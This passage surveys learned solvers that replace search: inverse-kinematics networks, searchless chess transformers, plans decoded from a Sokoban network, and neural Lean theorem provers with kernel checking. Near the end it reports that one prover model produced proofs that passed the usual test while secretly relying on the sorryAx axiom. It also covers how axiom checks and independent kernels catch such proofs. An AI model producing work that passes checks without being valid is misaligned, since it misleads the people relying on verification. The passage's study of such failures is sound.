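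The network was not always faster either. On an ordinary processor, one pose for the six-joint arm took 0.05 milliseconds (ms) with the analytic formula, 0.9 ms with TRAC-IK and 1.8 ms with the network. At those speeds, no number of poses would make up for the time spent on training. Processing 32 poses together reduced the network's time to about 0.05 ms per pose, so training a network in advance made sense only for large batches. Von Oehsen and colleagues concluded that the learned solver is worthwhile only for arms with many spare joints and tasks that tolerate some error.

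### Sampling many solutions

A distal-teacher network gives one answer per pose. A generative model learns a probability distribution over the joint angles that reach a pose, and can draw as many samples as the user wants. This is useful when some solutions would hit an obstacle.

IKFlow, presented by Ames, Morgan and Konidaris (2022), in *IKFlow*, is a generative model called a normalizing flow. It starts with a list of random numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer leaves half of the numbers unchanged and uses them, together with the target pose, to compute a scale s and a shift t for the other half:

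new value = old value · exp(s) + t

The next layer changes a different subset. The final numbers are the joint angles, and different random numbers produce different solutions. Since every layer can be reversed exactly, training can calculate the probability the model gives each known solution and increase it. The training data came from running forward kinematics on randomly chosen joint angles.

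Ames and colleagues describe the samples as accurate to within 10 mm and 2 degrees. They tested ten designs with between 4 and 10 joints, drawing 250 solutions for each of 1,000 poses. Average errors ranged from 0.36 to 7.72 mm in position and from 0.15 to 2.81 degrees in orientation. The largest orientation error, for the seven-joint Panda arm, was outside the stated accuracy. The tests used a narrower range of random numbers than the training, which reduced the position error by about 30% but made the samples cover the set of solutions less well.

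*NODE IK* (Park, Schwartz and Park, 2022) replaces the series of layers with a continuous transformation. A network gives the direction and speed at which the numbers should change, and a numerical solver follows that motion until it reaches the joint angles. On the Panda arm, the position error was about half of IKFlow's, with 6.5% as many parameters. But the solver has to run the network repeatedly, and finding 1,000 solutions took 85.93 ms, compared with 14.97 ms for IKFlow and about 1 second for TRAC-IK. The two learned methods ran on a graphics card (an RTX 2080 Ti), which computes many solutions in parallel, while TRAC-IK ran on an ordinary processor.

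### Learned solvers in 2025 and 2026

Those results date from 2021 and 2022, and iterative solvers have since moved to graphics cards too. Yasutake and colleagues ran IKFlow and their own iterative solver, HJCD-IK, for the Panda arm on the same laptop. With a batch of 1,000 candidates, HJCD-IK took 4.22 ms and IKFlow took 49.78 ms. The average position error was less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre for HJCD-IK and about 2 mm for IKFlow. An established graphics-card solver, cuRobo, took 19.80 ms in the same test. *RoboKit* (2026) reports an iterative solver 7.1 to 11.5 times faster than cuRobo on this arm. Much of IKFlow's earlier advantage therefore seems to have come from the hardware.

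Learned solvers have become somewhat more accurate, but their errors are still measured in millimetres. *IKDiffuser* (Zhang and Jiao, 2025) reported average errors of 4.90 mm and 1.05° on a seven-joint Franka arm. *Generalized Inverse Kinematics via Conditional Flow* (Zhang, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2026) reported 4.73 mm and 0.78° with a model called GenGenIK. GenGenIK checks its samples with forward kinematics as it runs, and if a sample's error is above a threshold, it draws another and keeps the better one. cuRobo was still faster at the basic problem in large batches.

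GenGenIK did better than cuRobo on harder versions of the problem. For a mobile robot reaching for objects in furnished rooms that were not in its training data, 80.9% of GenGenIK's first attempts were valid, compared with 29.0% for cuRobo. In a two-handed task of flipping an object up, GenGenIK solved 98.0% of problems and cuRobo 22.0%. GenGenIK took about 31 ms to find a valid solution, while cuRobo took over a second. These results include a short numerical refinement of each guess. When Zhang and colleagues left tasks of picking things up from under a table out of the training data, success on them fell from 93.3% to 0%.

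### What is lost and what the forward test misses

The first drawback of using a network is that its solutions are inexact. Ames and colleagues note that many industrial arms can return to the same position to within 0.1 mm, so an error of 5 mm matters for precise work. An exact solver can remove this error by starting from the network's guess.

A learned solver also doesn't give a complete list of solutions. Suppose there is a post at (0.5, 0) next to the two-link arm. The solution (0°, 90°) would drive the first link into the post, while (90°, −90°) would avoid it. An analytic solver returns both, so if another obstacle blocked the second, a program could establish that the arm can't reach the target safely. Even if every solution sampled from a generative model hit the post, there could still be one that avoids it.

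A learned solver also can't prove that a pose is unreachable, although such proofs are already hard to get for complicated arms. One way to get one is to drop the most difficult constraints and show that the simpler problem has no solution, which means the original has none either. *IKSPARK* (2024) uses this method. But the relaxed problem often has solutions when the original has none. *Convex Iteration for Distance-Geometric Inverse Kinematics* (2021) describes a test on 10,000 poses that an analytic solver had ruled out by checking all eight possible solutions for collisions. The easiest cases had been removed, and the relaxation proved only 152 of the rest impossible.

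*Globally Optimal Inverse Kinematics as a Non-Convex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Program* (Votroubek and Kroupa, 2023) instead searches the whole space of joint angles for arms with up to ten joints. The method finds the best solution or establishes that none exists, and took 0.26 seconds on average for reachable poses of one seven-joint arm. But the commercial optimizer it uses returns no certificate, so the user has to trust the optimizer. *Globally Optimal Solution to Inverse Kinematics of 7DOF Serial Manipulator* (Trutman and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for seven-joint arms that also provides no certificate when it reports that a pose is unreachable.

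Direct computation can reveal a nearby singularity too. In the two-link formula, the cosine approaches 1 as the arm straightens. For the six-joint arm that von Oehsen and colleagues tested, TRAC-IK's success rate fell from 98.44% to 86.95% on poses with singular solutions, and its average time rose from 0.9 to 1.5 ms. The network's accuracy and speed hardly changed, which makes it more robust but also means that a program can't use either to detect a singularity. It can instead calculate the Jacobian at the network's answer.

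Forward kinematics shows only whether the hand would reach the target if the arm matched its specification. If the second link were actually 1.01 m long, the solution (0°, 90°) would still pass the test, but the hand would miss by 1 cm. The test also doesn't show whether a solution is the best available. In *LOInK*, Somerfield, Abood and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the joint angles that best meet a chosen objective, such as minimizing strain on the motors. For a four-legged climbing robot, the network produced near-optimal solutions 31 times faster on average than conventional optimization.

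Collisions need a separate check, because a robot can hit itself even when its hands are in the right place. In Zhang and Jiao's experiments, the robot would have hit itself in 0.49% of the solutions for the single Franka arm and in 8.18% of those for a mobile robot with two arms. A robot can also collide while moving between two collision-free configurations, so Zhang and colleagues also checked a series of intermediate positions along each path.

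## Planning without a visible search

The forward formula for a robot arm lets us check a proposed answer with one short calculation. Planning problems rarely have such a formula. Whether a chess move is good depends on the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on, so the obvious way to check the move is to run the search the network was meant to replace.

### What a search records

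A chess engine (a program that plays chess) builds a tree of possible moves and replies. It scores the positions where it stops and works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose White can either take a pawn or defend, and the search finds this:

| White's move | Black's reply | Result for White |
|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | Retreat | One pawn ahead |
| Take the pawn | Attack king and rook at once with a knight | Four pawns' worth behind |
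| Defend | Castle | Level |
| Defend | Attack on the other side | Level |

Black would choose the knight move, so taking the pawn is worth −4 and defending is worth 0. The engine defends, and its record contains the reason. Anyone who doubts it can play the knight move on a board or look for a reply that the search missed. A network that scores moves might output a 19% chance of winning for taking the pawn and 50% for defending. The ranking is the same, but a reader can't tell from the percentages that the knight move is the problem.

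A search record has gaps too. Engines skip branches that cannot affect the choice, and they must estimate the value of the positions where they stop. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, makes those estimates with a small neural network, so most of its lines end in a learned estimate. A forced checkmate is an exception. If the tree contains an answer to every possible reply until the king is mated, it is a proof that anyone can check using only the rules of chess.

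### Training a network on Stockfish's answers

Millidge's example of an amortized optimizer was a chess program that learns from millions of games instead of searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built one at Google DeepMind. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and extracted about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 ms on each legal move in each position. Its scores are in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula converts a score c into a chance of winning:

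win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 c))

Being one pawn ahead gives a win percentage of 59%, and being four behind gives 19%. The resulting dataset contained 15.3 billion scored moves. Scoring them without parallel processing would have taken about 8,864 days, or 24 years.

The largest network was a transformer with 270 million parameters (adjustable weights). It reads a position s and a move a, and outputs a probability P(z | s, a) for each of 128 equal ranges z of the winning chance. Training raises the probability of the range that contains Stockfish's estimate and of the ranges close to it. To choose a move, the program scores every legal move, typically about 30, and plays the one with the highest expected value:

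move(s) = argmax_a Σ_z z · P(z | s, a)

The program never generates the opponent's replies. It can't rely on memory either, since only 1.33% of the starting positions in its test puzzles appeared in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the network with Stockfish and two engines that combine a neural network with tree search: DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. The table uses Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91%.

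| Player | Tree search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| Leela, move-proposing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% | 4 ms |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |

A puzzle counted as solved only if every move of the solution was right. The network failed 4.6% of the puzzles and its teacher failed 0.2%, so replacing the teacher with the network multiplied the failure rate by 23. In games, the teacher's lead of 412 rating points corresponds to an expected score of about 91% against the network.

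On Lichess, the network reached a blitz (fast game) rating of 2895 against humans, which is typical of grandmasters, but only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network a chance to spoil its advantage. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also punish tactical mistakes more severely. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that in most of its losses to bots, the network lost because of a single tactical blunder. In one game, it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost a piece to a simple pawn move that a search only a few moves deep would have found.

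In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings run well above in-person ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

The number of layers matters because each layer can build on the previous layer's results, as each step of a search does. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping its number of parameters constant. It solved 54.7% of puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. More layers helped overall, but only up to about 16. This is consistent with the layers carrying out part of a search, but it doesn't show that they do.

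### The break-even point

The break-even formula from the first section, N = C / (s − n), shows how many moves the network would have to play to make up for its training. Stockfish took 1.525 seconds per position and the network 0.057. The training cost C includes at least the 8,864 days of scoring, or 766 million seconds:

N = 766,000,000 / (1.525 − 0.057) ≈ 522 million moves

This figure is close to the 530 million positions in the training data because scoring all the moves in one position took about as long as one full search. The network therefore has to replace about as many searches as went into its training. Counting the training run itself, which used 128 specialized chips, would raise the figure further.

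Stockfish also plays better for its extra time. Leela with search needs only 0.116 seconds, so compared with it the network would break even after about 13 billion moves, while playing 559 points worse. It would never break even against Leela's move-proposing network, which matches its rating in 4 ms. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how much of a search a network can learn, not to save time, and they call their models too slow to be practical.

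### Repetition and drifting

Two of the network's failures arise over several moves. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input is only the current position, so it can repeat moves in a winning position and draw the game. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that sets a move's winning chance to 50% if it would complete a third repetition. A network given the game's history might learn to do this itself, so part of the problem is missing input. But the added rule looks only one move ahead. The opponent can still steer the game towards a repetition that the network can no longer avoid, and a search given the history would find that danger.

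The other failure is drifting between winning plans. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate, but the training data recorded every such position as a 100% chance of winning. The network therefore gives a mate in three and a mate in five the same score. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have mated in three moves with a knight check, but it played a different knight check that led to mate in five. The slower mate would also have won, but the network starts afresh on the next move and may choose the first step of another plan. It can keep switching plans until it draws or even loses.

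Every score in such a sequence can be correct. Each move keeps a certain win, so the amortization gap measured one move at a time is zero, yet the sequence never reaches checkmate. A search avoids this because it records the distance to mate, which should fall with every move. Labels that included this distance might have helped the network too.

Ruoss and colleagues fixed the drifting by relying on Stockfish, which does search, to finish won games. If the network gives each of its top five moves a chance of winning above 99%, the program checks this with Stockfish and then plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. Some robot motion systems similarly keep an exact planner as a fallback for a fast network.

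The network's playing strength fell more in unfamiliar positions. The 9-million-parameter version was rated 1539 against bots in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess.

### Later searchless models

Newer networks play better with less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter transformer to imitate the moves that Leela chose with its search. The transformer has one internal unit for each of the 64 squares and takes account of how pieces move between them. It also receives the seven previous positions, which provide some of the history that the DeepMind network lacked. With a single pass per position, it reached an Elo of 2374 using about one fifty-sixth of the arithmetic of the DeepMind network, which reached 2299. A version that evaluates the result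 of each legal move reached 2466 and solved 97.2% of the puzzles.

Miłosz and colleagues then trained this network further by having it play against itself without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved most on them but lost about 260 Elo points in games. Puzzle scores alone are therefore a poor measure of how well a network has replaced search.

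The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a scale not comparable with the ones above. Monroe and colleagues' network added over 100 points when they put it inside Leela's search, and versions of Leela that used it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. Search also helps weaker networks. In *CHSM8* (2026), a comparison of chess models, ChessLFM gained about 310 points from a shallow search that raised its time per move from 24 to 759 ms.

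### Look-ahead inside chess networks

A network that plays well without a search program may still do something like a search internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) looked for this in Leela's move-proposing network, with the tree search switched off. It used activation patching, which replaces some of the network's internal numbers with those from another position and measures how much the output changes. In some tactical positions, the numbers on squares where a piece would land in a future move had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and along more than one line of play, though these varied greatly between positions.

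This look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override it. Miłosz and colleagues, summarizing such findings, write that on puzzles with one winning move, a Leela network often has the right move in its middle layers before the final layers favour a safer one. Their own starting network's second choice was the right move in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

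Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a position in which White can give checkmate immediately. An ordinary search would find the mate at its first step and stop, but Leela's network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and ranked it below a pawn capture at 35.8%. The researchers broke the network's calculation down into thousands of simpler features, many of which correspond to recognisable facts such as "own pawn on this square". They traced the error to a White pawn that had nothing to do with the mate. Without that pawn on the board, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%, and switching off only the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect.

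Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features behind this network's first choice of move with those behind its second across many other positions. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their features, which suggests that the network evaluates candidate moves in parallel rather than one after another.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Planning is easier to see in the puzzle game Sokoban, because a plan is a path on the board. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

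Researchers have focused on a network design called DRC, which has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It keeps its internal state from one move to the next, so it can continue earlier calculations. Its training uses no planner or model of the game's rules. The network tries moves and receives rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, with a small penalty for every step.

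In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked.

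A probe can also pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use. To test whether the network uses its plan, Bush and colleagues tried to change it. They built levels with a short and a long route, added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and added a direction pattern at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90.1% to 98.8% of attempts for the player's own path and in 56.2% to 80.6% for the path of a box. Random patterns of similar size worked in 27.8% to 33.7% of attempts for the player and 4.1% to 31.5% for a box. The plans influence what the network does, although attempts to redirect boxes often failed.

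In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a DRC network with 1.29 million parameters on harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The plans became longer and more accurate with more computation, and the network had learned to gain time for this computation by sometimes walking in circles at the start of a level. Its plan changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times.

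### How the network builds a plan

In a later study of the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read much of the planning method directly from its weights. The network stores 96 maps of the board, called channels. In 59 of them, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. The method has four parts:

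1. The network marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets.
2. Each pass through a layer extends these pieces by about a square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so paths tend to turn only when something blocks them.
3. A wall produces negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last squares. Another route can then grow from an earlier point. This is a form of backtracking.
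4. Where two directions compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

To test the third part, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive. The network then planned a route straight through the wall. They also predicted that the network would choose the route that connects first, even if it isn't the shortest. When they gave it two unfinished routes, each two squares from the target, it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. This behavior doesn't match the training reward, which penalized every extra step. In ordinary levels the mismatch is hard to notice because shorter routes usually connect first.

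The network had trained on 10-by-10 levels and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because its plans faded with distance. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend plans by 1.2, the network could solve such levels up to 25 by 25.

The explanation is still partial. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, but erasing those of the other 37 also reduced it by 10.5%. They cannot explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes alter its plan. They did find the same main structures in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

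Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. It found no separate value for each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. The later study found competing path segments whose strength works somewhat like an estimate of value. That is closer to search, but the network still doesn't produce a list of complete plans, each with a score.

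### A decoded plan and a logged search

A search log records the calculation that chose the move, and an inspector can rerun the program to confirm it. A probe, which produces a decoded plan, is a second trained model that makes its own errors. If a probe were right about each push 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 pushes in a sequence right only about 12% of the time.

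A probe also finds only what researchers trained it to find. Bush and colleagues had to guess that the network would represent directions square by square, and they could have missed a plan stored in another form. The later Sokoban study found that earlier probes had relied partly on channels that merely correlated with the plan. A probe for the chosen route also doesn't show which alternatives the network rejected or why, whereas a search log can contain the reply that ruled out a move.

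A decoded plan also may not determine the next action. On hard Sokoban levels, changing the plan for a box changed its movement as intended in only 49.3% of cases on average. The rate was 82.5% when any other direction that did not obviously trap the box counted as a success. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that some attempts failed because they changed one square and left contradictory information on the others.

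A simulator can check whether a decoded Sokoban plan would solve the level, but not whether the network will follow it. The best account of how such plans arise is for a network about 200 times smaller than DeepMind's chess transformer, playing a game where researchers could guess what a plan would look like. Researchers who probe language models study much larger networks, usually without a board on which to map the plan.

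## Theorem provers: learned search with a checked proof

Proving a theorem is often a much harder planning problem than choosing a chess move. But a finished proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, whereas there is usually no short evidence that a chess move is good. A prover can therefore rely on a neural network to find a proof that a simple program can then check.

### How a proof assistant works

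A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. This Lean proof shows that the square of an odd number is odd:

```
theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) (h : ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1) :
    ∃ m, n * n = 2 * m + 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
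  use 2 * k * k + 2 * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem that if n is 2k + 1 for some k, then n · n is 2m + 1 for some m. A list of tactics follows the word `by`. A tactic is a small program that works on a goal, meaning a statement that still needs a proof. It either proves the goal or replaces it with new ones.

| Tactic | What it does | Remaining goal |
|---|---|---|
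| `obtain` | Gives the number k a name | n · n = 2m + 1 for some m |
| `use` | Proposes a value for m | n · n = 2(2k · k + 2k) + 1 |
| `rw` | Replaces n with 2k + 1 | (2k + 1)(2k + 1) = 2(2k · k + 2k) + 1 |
| `ring` | Multiplies out both sides | None |

As the tactics run, Lean builds a proof object, a single expression that spells out every inference. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type, so a small program called the kernel checks a proof by checking that the expression has the right type. If `ring` had a bug and produced a false equation, the kernel would reject the expression, so nobody has to trust the tactics.

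The proof object is a certificate and the kernel is its checker, as in the certifying algorithms described earlier. The proof object leaves out the failed attempts, so it isn't a trace of the search. *Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026) notes that finished proofs are usually written for brevity and easy checking, and give little idea of how to find them. In the example, the proof gives the value of m without showing how it was found. A person would probably multiply out (2k + 1)² and then read off m.

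### Searching one tactic at a time

*LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026) describes step-by-step proving as a search through a graph whose nodes are sets of goals and whose edges are tactics. The proof is complete when no goals remain. The search is difficult because there are endless tactics to try at each step.

HyperTree Proof Search, a 2022 system from Meta, used a neural network to guide this search, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof later did so on a much larger scale. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built a small open prover that closely follows AlphaProof's method:

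1. The network reads a goal and proposes a few tactics.
2. Lean runs each one immediately. The program discards tactics that fail or lead back to an earlier goal.
3. If a tactic splits the goal, the program works on the parts separately. A proof by induction, for example, needs a proof of the base case and a proof of the induction step.
4. The network estimates how many steps remain, and the program uses this estimate to decide where to search next.

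Reaper-1, a similar prover presented by Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, chooses between the tactics at a goal by picking the one with the highest value of

γ^(k−1) + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here k is the estimated number of steps left, including this one, and P is the probability the network assigns to the tactic. N is the number of times the search has visited the goal, and n is the number of times it has followed this tactic from there. With γ = 0.99, the first term is 0.96 when k is 5 and 0.61 when k is 50. It is zero for a tactic that the search has not yet followed. The second term favours tactics with a high P that the search has rarely followed, and c sets its weight.

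The network therefore replaces other ways of choosing which tactics to try and which branches to pursue. The system still searches, and Lean still carries out every step.

Training then moves some of the search into the network. The prover attempts thousands of theorems and learns from the proofs that pass Lean's check. Wang and colleagues compared versions of Reaper-1 on 151 problems that every version had solved. With this training, the average search tree shrank from about 2,400 nodes to 119, and the average proof from 21.7 steps to 5.2. Part of the reduction came from longer tactics that each combined several operations, and the median time to run a tactic rose from 12.0 to 43.2 ms.

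The amount of computation used for training varies widely between provers. Kripner and Straka estimate that NanoProof used 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, including its final test. They estimate about 90 times as many for HyperTree Proof Search and about 63,000 times as many for AlphaProof. About 40% of AlphaProof's total was extra training for individual test problems, at 500 processor-days per problem. Because this training is done separately for each problem, it is not amortized.

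### Writing the whole proof at once

In whole-proof generation, a language model writes the complete Lean proof, often after reasoning at length, and Lean checks it only at the end. The model replaces the search program and must also work out which goals remain after each tactic. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 works this way. *OProver* (2026) adds a loop in which the model rewrites a failed proof using Lean's error messages and some verified proofs of similar theorems.

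The table compares provers on two benchmarks. MiniF2F contains problems from school olympiads and undergraduate courses, and PutnamBench contains problems from a difficult American university competition. NanoProof had 16 attempts at each problem and the others had 32.

| Prover | Method | Parameters | MiniF2F | PutnamBench | Reported training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof (2026) | Tactic search | 1 billion | 50.8% | Not tested | 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, including the final test |
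| Reaper-1 (2026) | Tactic search | 1.7 billion | 79.9% | 3.2% | 60 GPU-days of reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (2025) | Whole proof | 7 billion | 75.6% | 1.4% | Not disclosed |
| OProver-32B (2026) | Whole proof with revision | 32 billion | 93.3% | 11.3% | 65 billion tokens of extra pretraining, then further training |

The table does not compare the systems at equal compute. All but NanoProof started from existing language models, and the last column leaves out the training of those models. An attempt can also mean anything from one piece of text to a search with thousands of steps. Testing Reaper-1 on the 244 MiniF2F problems took about 3 hours on 32 graphics processors, or roughly 24 processor-minutes per problem.

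A problem counts as solved if any of the 32 attempts succeeds. This count is fair only because Lean can check which attempts are correct, and without a checker someone would have to read all of them.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, made a closer comparison by testing the same 8-billion-parameter model with and without search. Their search explores plans written in ordinary language. The model writes full Lean proofs for each plan, and the share that compile helps determine which plan to develop. With 32 proofs per problem, independent attempts solved 18 of 659 PutnamBench problems and the search solved 26. With 128 proofs, independent attempts solved 22 and the search solved 36. In a separate measurement at 32 proofs per problem, the search generated about a third less text than independent attempts. Even a model trained to write whole proofs can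 therefore benefit from search, though the PutnamBench results come from a single run.

Larger systems have gone far beyond these benchmarks. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. For comparison, Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long.

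### How large a proof can get

A certificate has to be stored and checked, and some are huge. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They turned the problem into a logical formula with one true-or-false variable per number. Each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, adds the conditions that at least one of its numbers is red and at least one is blue.

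The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, and the certificate is a list of colours that fits in less than a kilobyte. No such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof that the formula for this case is unsatisfiable took up almost 200 terabytes and took about two days to find on 800 processor cores. The researchers also published a 68-gigabyte version from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof, which saves storage but requires more computation to check.

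The way a proof is found can also make it large. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the exported proof object takes up 61.6 gigabytes. One independent checker, nanoda, checked it in 28 minutes using 80 parallel threads, and another, con-leche, took just over 3 minutes using 64.

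Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves exactly the same theorems and that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

NanoProof proved that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) in about 30 steps, and an automatic simplifier reduced the proof to three. The kernel accepts both versions because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

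### Trusting more than the kernel

Some goals can be proved by a long calculation, such as checking every case in a finite list. Lean's `decide` tactic has the kernel evaluate the calculation step by step, which can be very slow. The alternative, `native_decide`, compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof.

Lean's `native_decide` tactic proves a statement by running compiled code. This can be much faster than evaluating the statement in the kernel, but the proof object no longer contains the calculation, so another kernel can't recheck it. Anyone who relies on the theorem also has to trust Lean's compiler and any hand-written fast code that it substitutes for ordinary Lean functions. If one of those substitutes is wrong, `native_decide` can prove a false statement. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic, which proves facts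 about fixed-length binary numbers, relies on compiled code in a more limited way. An outside solver supplies an unsatisfiability proof, and a checker that has been proved correct in Lean runs as compiled code.

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms behind a theorem, so a reader can detect such shortcuts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Its heavy calculations ran inside the kernel. Five of them exceeded one independent checker's default step limit but passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

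Listing the axioms a proof depends on matters because an incomplete proof can still compile. In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, and it invokes an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything. A testing program normally rejects any proof that contains a `sorry`. But Vamshi and Yang found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B sometimes wrote proofs that compiled and passed this test while depending on `sorryAx`. The proofs relied on a known flaw in the `apply?` tactic, which fails to report the gap it leaves.

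| Method, PutnamBench problems | Passed the usual test | Passed the axiom check |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, 32 attempts | 13 | 9 |
| Whole proofs, 128 attempts | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 attempts | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 attempts | 44 | 25 |

With 128 attempts, over 40% of the apparent successes were false under either method. The search produced more false proofs in total, but the share was about the same, so the search may not be the cause. The same check found no false proofs from the other two models tested.

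Kripner and Straka had a similar problem. The interface between their prover and Lean originally skipped the kernel check after each tactic, and the prover produced 12 invalid proofs that the interface accepted. They now export every finished proof and have Lean check it in full.

In these cases, the surrounding software was at fault, but the kernel can also have bugs. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people discovered several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. His response was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. Running several independent checkers also helps, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them.

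Breitner says he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to. The DeepSeek proofs are a borderline case. Nobody asked for an exploit, but the proofs exploited the way Lean reports gaps in a proof rather than the kernel, and a model can learn a trick that passes a test without trying to cheat.

The people who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took account of these risks. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several checkers written in different programming languages examined an exported copy of the proof, which contained no code that could run and interfere with the checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

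### What the kernel cannot check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such claims, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, for instance, a short proof will pass the kernel and establish nothing useful.

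The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was fairly easy to trust because it is two lines long and was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of checked mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it over a year before the proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

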